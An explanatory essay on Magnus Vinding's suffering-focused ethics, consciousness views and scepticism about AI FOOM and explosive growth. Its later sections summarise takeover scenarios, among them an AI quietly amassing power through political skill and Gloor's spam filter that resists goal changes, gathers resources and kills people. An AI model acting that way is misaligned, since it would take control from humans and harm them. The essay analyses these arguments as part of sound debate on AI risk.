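# Magnus Vinding on reducing suffering, s-risks and the intelligence explosion

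## Early books on animals, minds and extinction, 2015–2018

Magnus Vinding is a Danish writer on ethics whose central question is how to reduce suffering in humans and all other sentient beings. According to the *About* page of his website, he has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen. Before that he studied at Roskilde University, where he moved between physics, psychology, philosophy, the history of science and geology. He co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020 and left it in 2026 to do independent research.

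Vinding's first book on animals, a case for veganism, came out in 2014. *Speciesism* followed in 2015, *Reflections on Intelligence* in 2016, *You Are Them* in 2017 and *Effective Altruism* in 2018. *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, published in 2020, defends his moral view at length. His Goodreads author page, *Magnus Vinding*, lists David Pearce and Brian Tomasik among his influences, and both appear constantly in the early work. Pearce is a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about suffering in nature and, possibly, in computers. Vinding counts both as friends, though he and Tomasik disagree sharply about what consciousness is.

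Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering. Its strictest version, negative utilitarianism, aims only to minimize suffering, whereas classical utilitarianism allows happiness to make up for it. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and many people in it think that AI will determine how the long-term future goes. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Some of them also fear FOOM, which Vinding has doubted since 2016. In this scenario, one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes everything else.

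### Speciesism and animals in the wild

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word for a leaflet circulated in Oxford in 1970. In a 1971 essay, which *Science and Speciesism* quotes, Ryder wrote that species and race are both vague classifications based largely on physical appearance, and that prejudice based on either has the same flaw.

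Vinding's 2015 book builds on that comparison. Most people agree that it is wrong to discount someone's pain because of race or sex, since neither affects how much the pain hurts. Species membership by itself doesn't affect that either, so anyone who rejects discounting pain by race or sex has no grounds for discounting it by species.

People usually resist the third step by pointing to something that tends to come with being human, such as language, reasoning or moral responsibility. Anti-speciesists reply that infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities lack these capacities, yet almost nobody concludes that it would be fine to farm them. They add that the capacities seem irrelevant, since a being can be in agony without language. They conclude that beings deserve moral concern because they are sentient, meaning they can have experiences. Giving equal weight to equal interests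 doesn't mean treating all beings the same, because some interests, such as an interest in voting, are ones that pigs and other animals don't have.

Some philosophers reject the comparison with race. Bernard Williams held that humans may side with humans because the human point of view is the one we have, without claiming that humans rank higher in the universe. But a racist could say something similar about his own group, so Williams needs to explain why loyalty is respectable in one case and not the other. Chappell raises a different objection in *What animal rights advocates get wrong*, accepting that animals have inherent value but wanting to ground it in love and attention rather than an argument about discrimination. The two approaches probably recommend much the same treatment for a caged hen, but they may well differ on wild animals, because loving a wild animal can mean wanting to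 leave it alone.

In *The Speciesism of Leaving Nature Alone*, a short 2016 essay, Vinding argues that if speciesism is wrong, then refusing to help non-human beings in nature is indefensible. Nobody would refuse to help a starving child because starvation is natural. In the subtitle, he goes further and proposes a "theoretical case" for what he calls wildlife anti-natalism, the idea that it would be better if many wild animals never came into existence.

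The second idea is less extreme than it sounds, given how most animals live. Many species produce hundreds or thousands of young and leave them to fend for themselves. As a result, Sebo (2021) points out in *Wild Animal Ethics*, the vast majority of wild animals die within days of birth. The deer and eagles in nature films are the survivors. If a human population lost nearly every child to starvation or predators in the first week of life, few people would call it a flourishing community that outsiders should respect.

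One reply is that wild animals clearly value their lives, since they struggle to keep them. *Does the Animal Rights Movement Encourage Wilderness Preservation*, on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, answers that the contestants in the *Hunger Games* novels also struggle to survive, and that doesn't make the games a good thing. The same page quotes Tom Regan, one of the founders of animal rights theory, who wanted wildlife managers to defend wild animals in the possession of their rights. So people within the animal movement disagree on this question. There is also a practical worry that, because ecosystems are hard to predict, a clumsy attempt to help could easily leave more animals suffering than before. Vinding seems to concede this with the word "theoretical" in his subtitle.

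In *The catastrophic rise of insect farming*, Vinding called it a disaster that the European Union authorised insects as feed for chickens and pigs in August 2021 and the farming of house crickets for human food in February 2022. He writes in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* that someone who begins with human poverty may turn to factory farming because it involves so many more animals, and then notice that factory farming is small next to wild-animal suffering, which might itself be small next to the moral catastrophes of the far future. Each step depends on an estimate of who can suffer. If newly hatched fish and crickets feel nothing, the number of suffering animals is far smaller.

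### What consciousness is, and whether a computer could suffer

Vinding (2016) argues in *Consciousness Realism*, an essay that Pearce edited, that consciousness is both real and physical. He holds that whether someone is in agony, and what the agony is like, are facts that do not depend on how an outside observer interprets them. He also argues that a conscious state is itself a certain kind of physical state.

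Vinding argues against Tomasik, who takes the eliminativist view that "We're not conscious but only think we are." Tomasik reasons that any thought can contain a bug, and that our conviction that we have some special inner property is more likely to be a bug than a discovery, because the property adds complexity and explains almost nothing. Vinding answers that consciousness is the thing to be explained, not a hypothesis someone introduced. By Tomasik's reasoning, one could also reject gravity or protein folding because the world would be simpler without them. Vinding adds that the denial undermines itself, since the belief that there is no consciousness appears in consciousness, like every belief we are aware of.

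This works well against someone who says that nothing is there at all, but it is less clear that Tomasik says so. Vinding was answering Tomasik's essay *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk. The essay calls one theory on which mind is everywhere "a poetic way of expressing" a plain materialism, and treats the difference as a matter of words. The philosopher Frankish describes a related view, illusionism, which rejects only the "phenomenal" properties that philosophers have traditionally thought make experience conscious. Critics think illusionists deny consciousness itself and so undermine ethics. Vinding makes much the same charge against eliminativism when he compares relieving suffering without consciousness to preserving unicorns. But an illusionist can agree that people in agony are in a state they desperately want to escape, and can care about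 that.

Vinding's argument about the physical basis of suffering draws on evolution. Injury and hunger feel bad, food and safety feel good, and this pattern looks like a product of natural selection, just as hearts and lungs do. Certain mutations in the gene SCN9A leave people unable to feel physical pain, so pain needs particular structures and doesn't automatically come with a functioning body. Vinding concludes that suffering is a complex physical phenomenon and that rocks and plants very probably don't suffer.

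In *Thinking of Consciousness as Waves*, Vinding (2018) uses a comparison with sound to explain how consciousness can be physical at every level without electrons having minds. Adding simple sine waves together can produce any song, but a single faint wave lasting a split second is not music. Similarly, the simplest physical systems may have only a crude "phenomenal noise", while brains have something like a song. The comparison also helps with vagueness. People may disagree about what counts as a song, but whether a recording contains a tone of 440 hertz is a matter of fact. In the same way, whether a particular state is one of suffering can be a matter of fact even if the boundary around "consciousness" is fuzzy.

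Vinding then argues that differences between states of consciousness are the basis of good and bad, and that agony is bad in itself, whatever anyone thinks about it. This is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of opinion. It needs one more premise than his realism about consciousness, because one can grant that agony exists and still ask why it gives anyone else a reason to act. Vinding answers that anyone who knows what extreme suffering is like already understands a good deal about why it matters. Kammerer (2024) disputes this point in *Sentientism still under threat*, where he defends his earlier argument that phenomenal consciousness probably has no moral significance. If that argument is correct, sentience cannot be the moral criterion, even if Vinding is right about everything else.

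The physical view makes Vinding doubtful about digital minds. A computer doesn't need electricity and could be built out of billiard balls. The inference that a computer running the right program would be conscious looks much stranger in that case than when the computer, like a brain, consists of many tiny parts that send each other electrical signals. A computer could also perform just one calculation a month. Vinding finds it inconceivable that such a machine would have a single unified experience of a beach and warm sunshine, though he adds that this does not prove it impossible. He also points out that a simulation of a gas under high pressure never creates that pressure inside the computer, however detailed it is. He suspects that consciousness is like pressure in this respect, and he thinks nobody can say with confidence that it isn't.

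The argument depends on whether pressure is the right comparison. A simulated adding machine really does add, even though a simulated storm is not wet. If suffering depends on what a system does with information, it is more like addition than pressure. *Abandoning functionalism*, an online essay on Vinding's side of this question, drew a similar reply: a system that carried out all the functions of consciousness, and behaved exactly like a conscious human, would in some real sense be computing that human's conscious thoughts. Vinding's appeal to unity is also weaker than it first looks. Neurons are separate cells with gaps between them, and it is no easier to see how they produce one experience of a beach than how a computer's parts would. Something in the brain makes this happen, and until someone finds out what, it is hard to rule out that a computer could have it too.

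This matters for s-risks because a future civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulated minds. If Vinding's suspicion is correct, simulations on ordinary computers contain no suffering, even if they convincingly appear to suffer, but if he is wrong, they might contain most of the suffering there will ever be. His view also awkwardly implies that, because physical structure determines whether a mind suffers, the same program could suffer on one kind of hardware and feel nothing on another, while behaving identically on both.

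*Reflections on Intelligence* is mostly about whether machines could suddenly outgrow the rest of civilisation, but one excerpt, *Consciousness: Orthogonal or Crucial?*, is about whether a superintelligence must be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and general wisdom, and left open whether it would be conscious. Vinding argues that anything meeting this definition would have to be conscious. Wisdom includes wisdom about ethics, and judging whether extreme suffering deserves overriding priority requires knowing what suffering is like. Science includes the science of the conscious mind, where reports of experience are basic data, and an unconscious system has no experience to report.

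Vinding is partly right, since a system that feels nothing cannot supply first-person observations, just as a person born with the SCN9A mutation cannot describe how a toothache feels. But that person could still run an excellent pain laboratory, collecting other people's descriptions, finding the nerve pathways and inventing a better painkiller, and nobody would call them clueless about the field. An unconscious system would likewise have to get one kind of data from others, but the argument doesn't show that it would do worse overall. Vinding wrote it before large language models, which are trained on the writing of conscious people and now produce fluent moral argument, though no one has shown that they feel anything. He could reply that they only rearrange what humans know. Still, a judge who didn't know where the answers came from might well prefer the machine's, and then "wisdom" would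 have to mean something other than giving good answers.

The argument also gives no reason to think AI is safer. A machine can plan, invent and deceive without knowing what pain is like, and it might be worse to give power to a machine that doesn't know what suffering is than to one that does.

### One subject in many bodies

In *You Are Them*, a book of under sixty pages, Vinding (2017) asks what follows for personal identity if there is no soul. His answer is close to open individualism, the claim that all conscious beings are in a sense the same subject.

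Most people assume that a single self runs from their childhood to their death and that other people have different ones. A soul would explain this, but without one there is only a body whose matter keeps changing and a brain whose memories and character drift. Resemblance and a chain of causes connect a person at twenty to the same person at eighty. Both come in degrees, and both also connect different people, only more weakly. So nothing in the physical world marks the sharp border that the ordinary idea of a self requires. One can conclude either that no subject lasts beyond the moment or that a single subject is present wherever there is experience. On either view, a person's own future no longer has a unique claim on their concern.

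This view is meant to close the gap between prudence and altruism. It would be irrational to refuse a cheap anaesthetic for tomorrow's operation merely because the pain is not happening now. If the patient in the next bed is "you" in the same sense as tomorrow's patient, it is just as irrational to ignore him. In his endorsement of the book, Pearce writes of joining ethics and rational self-interest into "a seamless package".

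An obvious objection to open individualism is that nobody feels their neighbour's toothache. This objection is weaker than it seems, because nobody feels next week's toothache either, and people still book the dentist. A deeper objection concerns the separateness of persons. Critics of utilitarianism say that it treats people as containers for well-being, so that losing one person hardly matters as long as another has the same well-being. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* illustrates this with a rescuer who has two poison victims and enough antidote for one. We expect her to feel that each victim matters in his own right and that saving one doesn't cancel the loss of the other. Open individualism appears to imply that no separate person was lost.

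Open individualism, the view that everyone is the same subject, ought to trouble a suffering-focused writer in particular. In an essay on the value of life, Vinding retells Ursula K. Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one locked-up child, and asks whether the good lives of some can justify the terrible lives of others. Much of the story's force comes from the child suffering while other people benefit. If the child and the citizens are the same subject, the arrangement starts to look like a painful treatment that someone undergoes for the sake of later pleasure. Vinding can reply that extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness even within a single life, but that claim needs a defence that open individualism cannot provide.

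### Why not aim for extinction?

A famous objection to negative utilitarianism is that an empty world contains no suffering, so someone who wants to minimise suffering should apparently welcome the end of all life. Anti-natalists such as the philosopher David Benatar think it is wrong to bring new people into existence. They draw a gentler version of the same conclusion, that humanity should stop having children and die out.

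Vinding was once a classical utilitarian. He mentions in passing that he became a negative utilitarian after meeting a modest number of arguments he had not considered before. *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2022) includes a piece on why he "used to" consider the absence of sentience tragic. So his opposition to extinction does not rest on the view that an empty universe would be a loss.

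In *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, Vinding (2015) argues against human extinction as a way to minimise future suffering, because he thinks humanity has to engage with the world to do so. If humans died out, wild animals would go on starving and being eaten, with nobody left who could even in principle help them. Evolution might produce another technological species, with no guarantee of better values, and any suffering elsewhere in the universe would continue. Even if humanity abolished suffering on Earth, someone would have to remain to reduce the risk of its return. In a line from *Suffering-Focused Ethics* reproduced on Goodreads, Vinding writes that suffering might re-emerge even if we had abolished it throughout the living world, and that this risk "would always be worth reducing".

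This also explains how Vinding can reject anti-natalism for humans and entertain it for wildlife. Humans, unlike newly hatched cod, might one day relieve the suffering of other species.

The 2015 argument is good against the idea that extinction is an easy way out, but its weak point is the word "might". By Vinding's own figures, humans inflict terrible suffering on more than a trillion fish a year and keep tens of billions of chickens and turkeys in factory farms. If humanity carried such habits to other planets, it could create far more suffering than it ever prevented. Whether human survival would reduce suffering is therefore an empirical question, and people who have thought about it for years do not sound sure of the answer. On a related question, Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* cites Tomasik's estimate of a 52 percent chance that advanced AI under human control would lead to less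 suffering than AI outside human control. The 2015 argument still supports the more modest conclusion that those who care about suffering will probably do more good by trying to change what humanity does than by trying to end humanity, not least because most people would never agree to extinction.

Pearce is far more hopeful about where engagement could lead. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he proposed using genetic engineering to phase out suffering in humans and eventually in the rest of nature, so that life would run on different degrees of well-being. The SCN9A mutations show that this is not pure fantasy, but also that it is difficult. People who feel no pain injure themselves badly, so an engineered creature would need some other signal to make it pull away from a fire. Predators would also have to change or disappear. *Nature Without Suffering*, an essay on Pearce's website, reverses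 the scenario to make this less shocking. It imagines an alien civilisation on a predator-free planet deliberately engineering some of its animals into predators, and argues that since this would horrify us, we should not insist on keeping the predators we have.

Vinding shares Pearce's goal and much of his outlook, but differs in emphasis. Pearce proposes an end state and a technology for reaching it, while Vinding thinks that no end state is secure and that people use technology only for what they want. Factory farming, for example, could be ended without any new genetics, and continues because most people don't mind it enough.

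That concern with values shapes *Effective Altruism* (Vinding, 2018), which Vinding dedicated to Pearce and revised in 2022. The early chapters cover the usual topics of an introduction to the movement, such as donations, careers and the long-term future. The book then turns to the "cruciality" of being clear about values, followed by chapters on suffering-focused ethics, sympathy for intense suffering and anti-speciesism. The order makes sense given the earlier books. Two people can agree on the evidence about charities and still have conflicting goals if one wants a future with as many happy beings as possible and the other wants to prevent the worst suffering.

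## Doubts about an intelligence explosion, from 2016

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky restates Good's idea that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a still smarter one, until the machines vastly exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks the key issue is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. The process speeds up if these returns are high enough and slows to a stop if they are low.

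Vinding has argued against this view since *Reflections on Intelligence*, published in 2016 and revised in 2024. People often mix up three claims in this debate: that AI will improve very fast, that the economy will grow at many times today's rate, and that a single system will overtake everyone (FOOM). One can believe the first without the second, or the first two without the third. Vinding is sceptical of all three, but his arguments are much better against FOOM than against fast progress in AI.

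### Two meanings of "intelligence"

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In ordinary speech the word means something narrower, roughly what an IQ test measures. Vinding's main objection is that people switch from one meaning to the other. They observe that a machine may soon think better than any human, and conclude that it will also be better than humanity at achieving its goals. But achieving goals depends on tools, energy, institutions and culture as well as on thinking.

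In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to an essay by Lukas Gloor, Vinding (2018) illustrates the difference by imagining that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would drive no faster, and the energy supply would be the same. People might improve their machines more quickly, but only up to a point, because most machines and energy technologies already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 25 percent can double its efficiency at most twice. After that, people would have to build more machines and power plants, which takes machines and power.

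In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Sotala (2017) thought the book made this case more compellingly than anyone had before. As Sotala summarises it, a person's abilities come from a brain and a body, but also from physical devices, inherited ideas and an economy of specialists. Almost anyone in a rich country can get a laptop delivered, though nobody could build one alone. To defeat humanity, an AI would therefore have to match civilisation rather than a single clever human, and the easiest way to get civilisation's resources would be to cooperate with it.

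The IQ example is less helpful for judging the risk of takeover, because it makes everyone smarter at once, so nobody gains an advantage. If only one company's staff woke up with an IQ of 200, cars would still drive no faster, but the company might well end up owning a lot more. Vadim Kosoy made the related point, in a comment on Sotala's review, that power in human society is very unequal, and an AI could join that society, use charisma and political skill to gather most of the power, and only then prepare to do without people. It would also start with all the knowledge humanity has accumulated, so it wouldn't have to repeat the history that produced it.

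Vinding has another reason to think that replacing people would take a long time. Much of what runs the economy is know-how that nobody has written down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig, and newcomers can only learn it by trial and error. Sotala replied that such knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI was quickly getting good at. DeepMind's software had already made Google's data centres 15 percent more energy-efficient, even though Google's engineers had optimised them heavily. Sotala also expected companies to install more sensors once the data became valuable. This reply has held up well for any skill that leaves traces in text, images or measurements, but less well for manual work, where someone still has to collect the data.

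### Machines that improve machines

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion includes a turning point when machines become better than people at designing machines. In an excerpt from the book, Vinding answers that machines have long helped to design their successors, and borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design chips. Better chips give it better computers, which run more detailed simulations and take over more design work from its engineers, so the next chips are better still. Intel is a self-improving system with superhuman abilities, but it never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Both Intel's and Google's growth slowed as the companies got larger.

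Intel's chips got faster but its engineers did not, which is a problem for this example. Each improvement still depended on people thinking at human speed, and an intelligence explosion is supposed to start when that is no longer true. Vinding answers that even if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon limit them too, and improving those means improving the whole economy.

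How much this matters depends on what share of the work is thinking. If half the time needed to develop a better AI system goes into thinking and half into making chips and running experiments, then making the thinking instantaneous would only double the speed of progress. If thinking takes up 99 percent of the time, progress could become a hundred times faster. Nobody knows the right figure, and it probably differs between software and hardware. Programmers can test a new training method on existing chips, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. So AI might improve a great deal through software alone before Vinding's bottlenecks held it back.

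Some evidence on this appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they have not seen. METR (November 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard formulas relating loss to computing power and data would have suggested a slowdown.

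The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) had tested something narrower in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently found, which the models had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

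These results are compatible. METR's figure reflects everything that went into OpenAI's models, including the work of its human researchers, so it shows that progress sped up but not that AI was the reason. Epoch's test measures what AI can do by itself, but only on one problem. Together, the results suggest that progress is fast but still involves human researchers. The speed-up counts against Vinding's 2023 expectation that the relative pace of AI progress would probably slow within a few years, but the results don't yet undermine his doubt that AI can drive the whole process by itself.

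Energy is a constraint, though perhaps a distant one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that AI's share of the world's electricity, which it puts at 0.1 to 0.3 percent, could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses today. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase. Vinding's figures concern efficiency, and a technology that can't become more efficient can still become more common. Some technologies also have more room to improve than his examples. When it is 10 degrees colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about thirty times the energy it uses, while real ones deliver about four times. But the amount of energy available is little guide to how quickly anyone could build the solar panels, and Vinding's doubts are mostly about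 speed.

### Chimpanzees and chess

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls it deceptive to say that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, a comparison often made by people who expect an AI takeover. Individual humans are not as far ahead of chimpanzees as they look, and chimpanzees even have better working memory. Vinding argues that a tribe of thirty humans without inherited knowledge would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. Modern humans stand out because they have symbolic language and technology that each generation builds on.

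Vinding describes both as steps from zero to one, which nobody can take twice. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a greater mind could only improve those predictions slightly. He adds that early humans presumably had much the same potential as we do and still took thousands of years to develop science, which means that culture was responsible for much of that development. And because we have general theories, future machines need not baffle us as we baffle chimpanzees. Naam points out that we can already calculate how much computing a machine built around a star could do, and how long its messages to other stars would take.

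But a chimpanzee raised in a house full of physics books doesn't learn physics. Some difference in the brain, perhaps a fairly small one, made all that culture possible, and Vinding agrees that humans have a special capacity for language and social learning. Machines might have some other capacity that makes just as much possible, and the ability to be copied is an obvious candidate. A physicist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and can pass on only what students absorb, whereas a program that has learned something can be duplicated in minutes.

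Vinding uses chess to argue against a related picture, a scale of intelligence that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90, Einstein at 100 and future AI hundreds of points higher. Humans are close together on this scale but far apart in chess ratings. An early beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen reached the human record of 2882, and Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3600. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half. The gap of roughly 700 points between Carlsen and perfect play would therefore give Carlsen an expected score of about 1.7 percent, but the gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times as wide. Computers needed over four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices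 to beating the world champion in 1997.

Chess programs have since passed the supposed ceiling of 3600. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, gives Stockfish a rating of about 3653, while *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives 3700. Against a 3700-rated opponent, Carlsen at his peak would have an expected score of 0.9 percent. Engines get their ratings mainly by playing each other, so the comparison with humans is rough, but the 3600 estimate was probably too low. This does not undermine Vinding's point about the width of the human range.

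It is less clear how much this point matters. Someone who scores 1 percent against an opponent loses nearly every game, even if a beginner would do worse. Chess also has a ceiling, since nobody can play better than perfectly, and there is no reason to think that science or business has one so close to the best humans. The Stockfish essay adds that the program wins without understanding every position better than every human. An AI could likewise win a struggle for control while remaining worse than people at many things. Understanding a machine in general terms doesn't help much either, since a club player who knows the rules and principles of chess still can't stop Stockfish from winning.

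On the other hand, chess players start with the same pieces, while a new AI system would start with far fewer resources than the rest of the world. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite being two pawns down. So better thinking can make up for some shortage of material, but an engine that started with only its king would almost certainly lose.

### Will economic growth explode?

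In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, Vinding (2021) starts from the fact that most long-range economic projections show growth declining. Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was coming to an end. The combined performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers had fallen below what the trend from 1993 to 2013 predicted for the fastest one alone.

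In an essay first written in 2017, Vinding had also looked at long-run economic growth. The world economy grew by about 6 percent a year around 1965, but by only about 3 percent a year after doubling three more times. Earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth. Physics limits growth in any case. If energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would rise tenfold every century, and solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth in less than 350 years. But limits centuries away don't rule out an explosion before then. The economist Robin Hanson expects a new era in which the economy doubles every couple of weeks, and Vinding notes that such growth would reach the limits sooner.

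In 2022 Vinding reduced the disagreement to two models. In one, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck to growth, so growth accelerates sharply once machines think better than people. In the other, which he prefers, thinking is one bottleneck among many, and growth continues roughly as before. He put the chance that self-improving AI would make the economy double in less than a year at under 20 percent. As evidence, he pointed out that growth has slowed even though computers have been superhuman at calculation since about 1950.

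One can accept the second model and still expect an explosion. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do the work of researchers, money can again buy more researchers, and the loop could restart. Vinding considers this the most plausible way for growth to explode, but doubts that hardware could expand fast enough. His evidence from calculators is weaker here, because people still have to do everything else when a machine can only multiply.

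Bottlenecks may not prevent a burst of growth either. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that they often still allow a large one-off rise in output, and that growth could accelerate if this rise came quickly. A single doubling of output from automation would add about 1.4 percent a year to growth if it took fifty years, and about 15 percent a year if it took five. For a gain of a given size, the effect on growth depends on how fast companies can put AI to use.

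One claim in the 2021 essay turned out to be wrong. Vinding wrote that the rapid rise in computing power used for the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018. He also thought much of the rise had been unsustainable, given that DeepMind lost $572 million in 2018 alone. Epoch AI found in "Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4–5x per year" (May 2024) that this rate had held from 2010 to 2024.

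His forecast for the economy has done better. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, about the same rate as in the 2010s. This is a weak test, because most people who predict explosive growth expect it after AI can do nearly all human work, and it can't do that yet. Still, the last few years show that AI can improve very quickly while the economy grows at about its usual rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* similarly says that an intelligence explosion is coming but doubts that the economy will explode.

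### One system or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated FOOM at length, and Vinding says they mainly disagreed about whether growth would be concentrated in one system or spread across an economy of machines. He sides with Hanson that spread-out growth is "considerably more likely", because innovation consists mostly of many small insights and tools from many different places, but he doesn't share Hanson's expectation of explosive growth. Sotala recounts an economic version of this argument by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall. While one AI is improving itself, everyone else is improving too, so the AI does best to specialise in what it is good at and buy the rest.

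Vinding also suggests two biases that could make FOOM seem likelier than it is. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that humans evolved in egalitarian bands that kept watch for anyone trying to dominate the others, so we may be primed to look for an upstart. Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, thinks that Westerners in particular credit inventions to lone heroes, although several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Vinding presents these only as reasons for somewhat more scepticism, and they may not justify even that. Most people expect the next decade to resemble the last one, which makes FOOM seem less likely, and our ancestors may have watched for upstarts because upstarts sometimes succeeded in dominating others.

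Vinding (2017) compiled *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* because believers in a hard takeoff had written whole books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while sceptics usually wrote a blog post or two and went back to subjects they found more important. The list, which he last updated in 2023, gathers the sceptics' pieces. He doesn't endorse all of them, and says that some of Steven Pinker's arguments make scepticism look ignorant. Some of the writers merely think that other scenarios are more likely than FOOM. The list is useful for finding objections, but its length isn't evidence that they are right.

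Vinding is right that fast AI development need not be concentrated, but speed makes concentration easier. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. The leader's system is about 19 percent more capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. A lead that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive, unless the other developer can copy the leader's methods or buy access to its system.

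So far the leading developers have stayed close together. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best public model second, behind Anthropic's ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..."). In October 2026 both companies' AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. According to Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), the company's model found the core of the proof on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its own. This is the kind of simultaneous discovery that Henrich describes, and it fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

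Distributed growth could still go badly for people. In Hall's scenario, a community of AI systems grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. If it hired a human for a task that another digital mind could finish in what felt like an hour, the wait would feel like a month and a half. Such minds might trade with us at first and later only with each other. They would probably still need humans for manufactured goods, at least until they could run the factories themselves.

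## Whether altruists should put AI first, from 2018

In September 2018, Vinding argued that if a single AI system is unlikely to take over the world, people who want to reduce suffering may do more good by working on something other than AI. He was replying point by point to Lukas Gloor, then a researcher at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Both men want to reduce suffering, and Vinding attributes most of their disagreement to confused concepts, such as the two senses of "intelligence", and the rest to disagreements about facts.

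### Gloor's case

Gloor (2016), in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, cites a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. He puts the chance that machines surpass human intelligence this century above 15 percent, even on highly conservative assumptions. He argues that more intelligence wouldn't make a machine kinder, because it makes a system better at pursuing its goals without changing them. His deliberately silly example is a superintelligent spam filter that understands that people object to dying. Its only goal is to stop spam, and the surest way to do that is to take over the planet and kill everyone who might send it.

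Almost any final goal would give such a system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals. A spam filter, for example, may end up blocking less spam if it lets its makers rewrite it. Even a modest goal could lead a maximising system to expand into space, because once it is 99.99 percent certain of success, it will use more computers to become 99.991 percent certain. This expansion could cause astronomical suffering if, for example, the AI used sentient workers, or simulated evolution on many planets to learn what aliens might be like. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from a few rare and terrible scenarios, much as most war deaths come from a few very large wars.

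Gloor also calls AI "the ultimate lever" on the future because an AI that protects its goals could keep them for millions of years, whereas the good that altruists do today fades over the centuries as societies change. Critics may compare this argument to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Gloor answers that smarter-than-human AI and space settlement are realistic possibilities that need no new physics. He doesn't conclude that everyone should do technical work on alignment, and he leaves open whether a narrow or a broad strategy would influence AI best.

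### One goal, and indifference by default

Vinding doubts that a powerful AI would have a single goal to protect. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that a robot built to play good chess would try to acquire resources and resist changes to its goal. Vinding replies that the robot would need an enormous range of skills to do this, and that it is extremely hard to build them all into a machine and keep them all directed at chess. Some of the robot's parts would exist to keep the whole system running. If these parts conflicted with the goal of playing chess, they might override it, since human drives compete in the same way.

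This is a good objection to the idea that altruists can determine the future by choosing an AI's goals, because that wouldn't work if the goals drifted. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AI is dangerous, since humans took over the planet despite having competing drives.

Vinding also asks what "by default" means when Gloor says that AI would by default be indifferent to us. He argues that companies make software people want to buy, so the economy will tend to produce AI that serves people even if no altruist intervenes. Successive versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, all aimed at winning at Go, and the hard part was making them good at it. The makers of Gloor's spam filter have the opposite problem, since they can give it the power to conquer the world but can't get it to do what they meant. Vinding compares its sudden appearance to that of a Bugatti in the Stone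 Age. He adds that developers would not have to get everything right on the "first try", because they would build many slightly weaker models beforehand.

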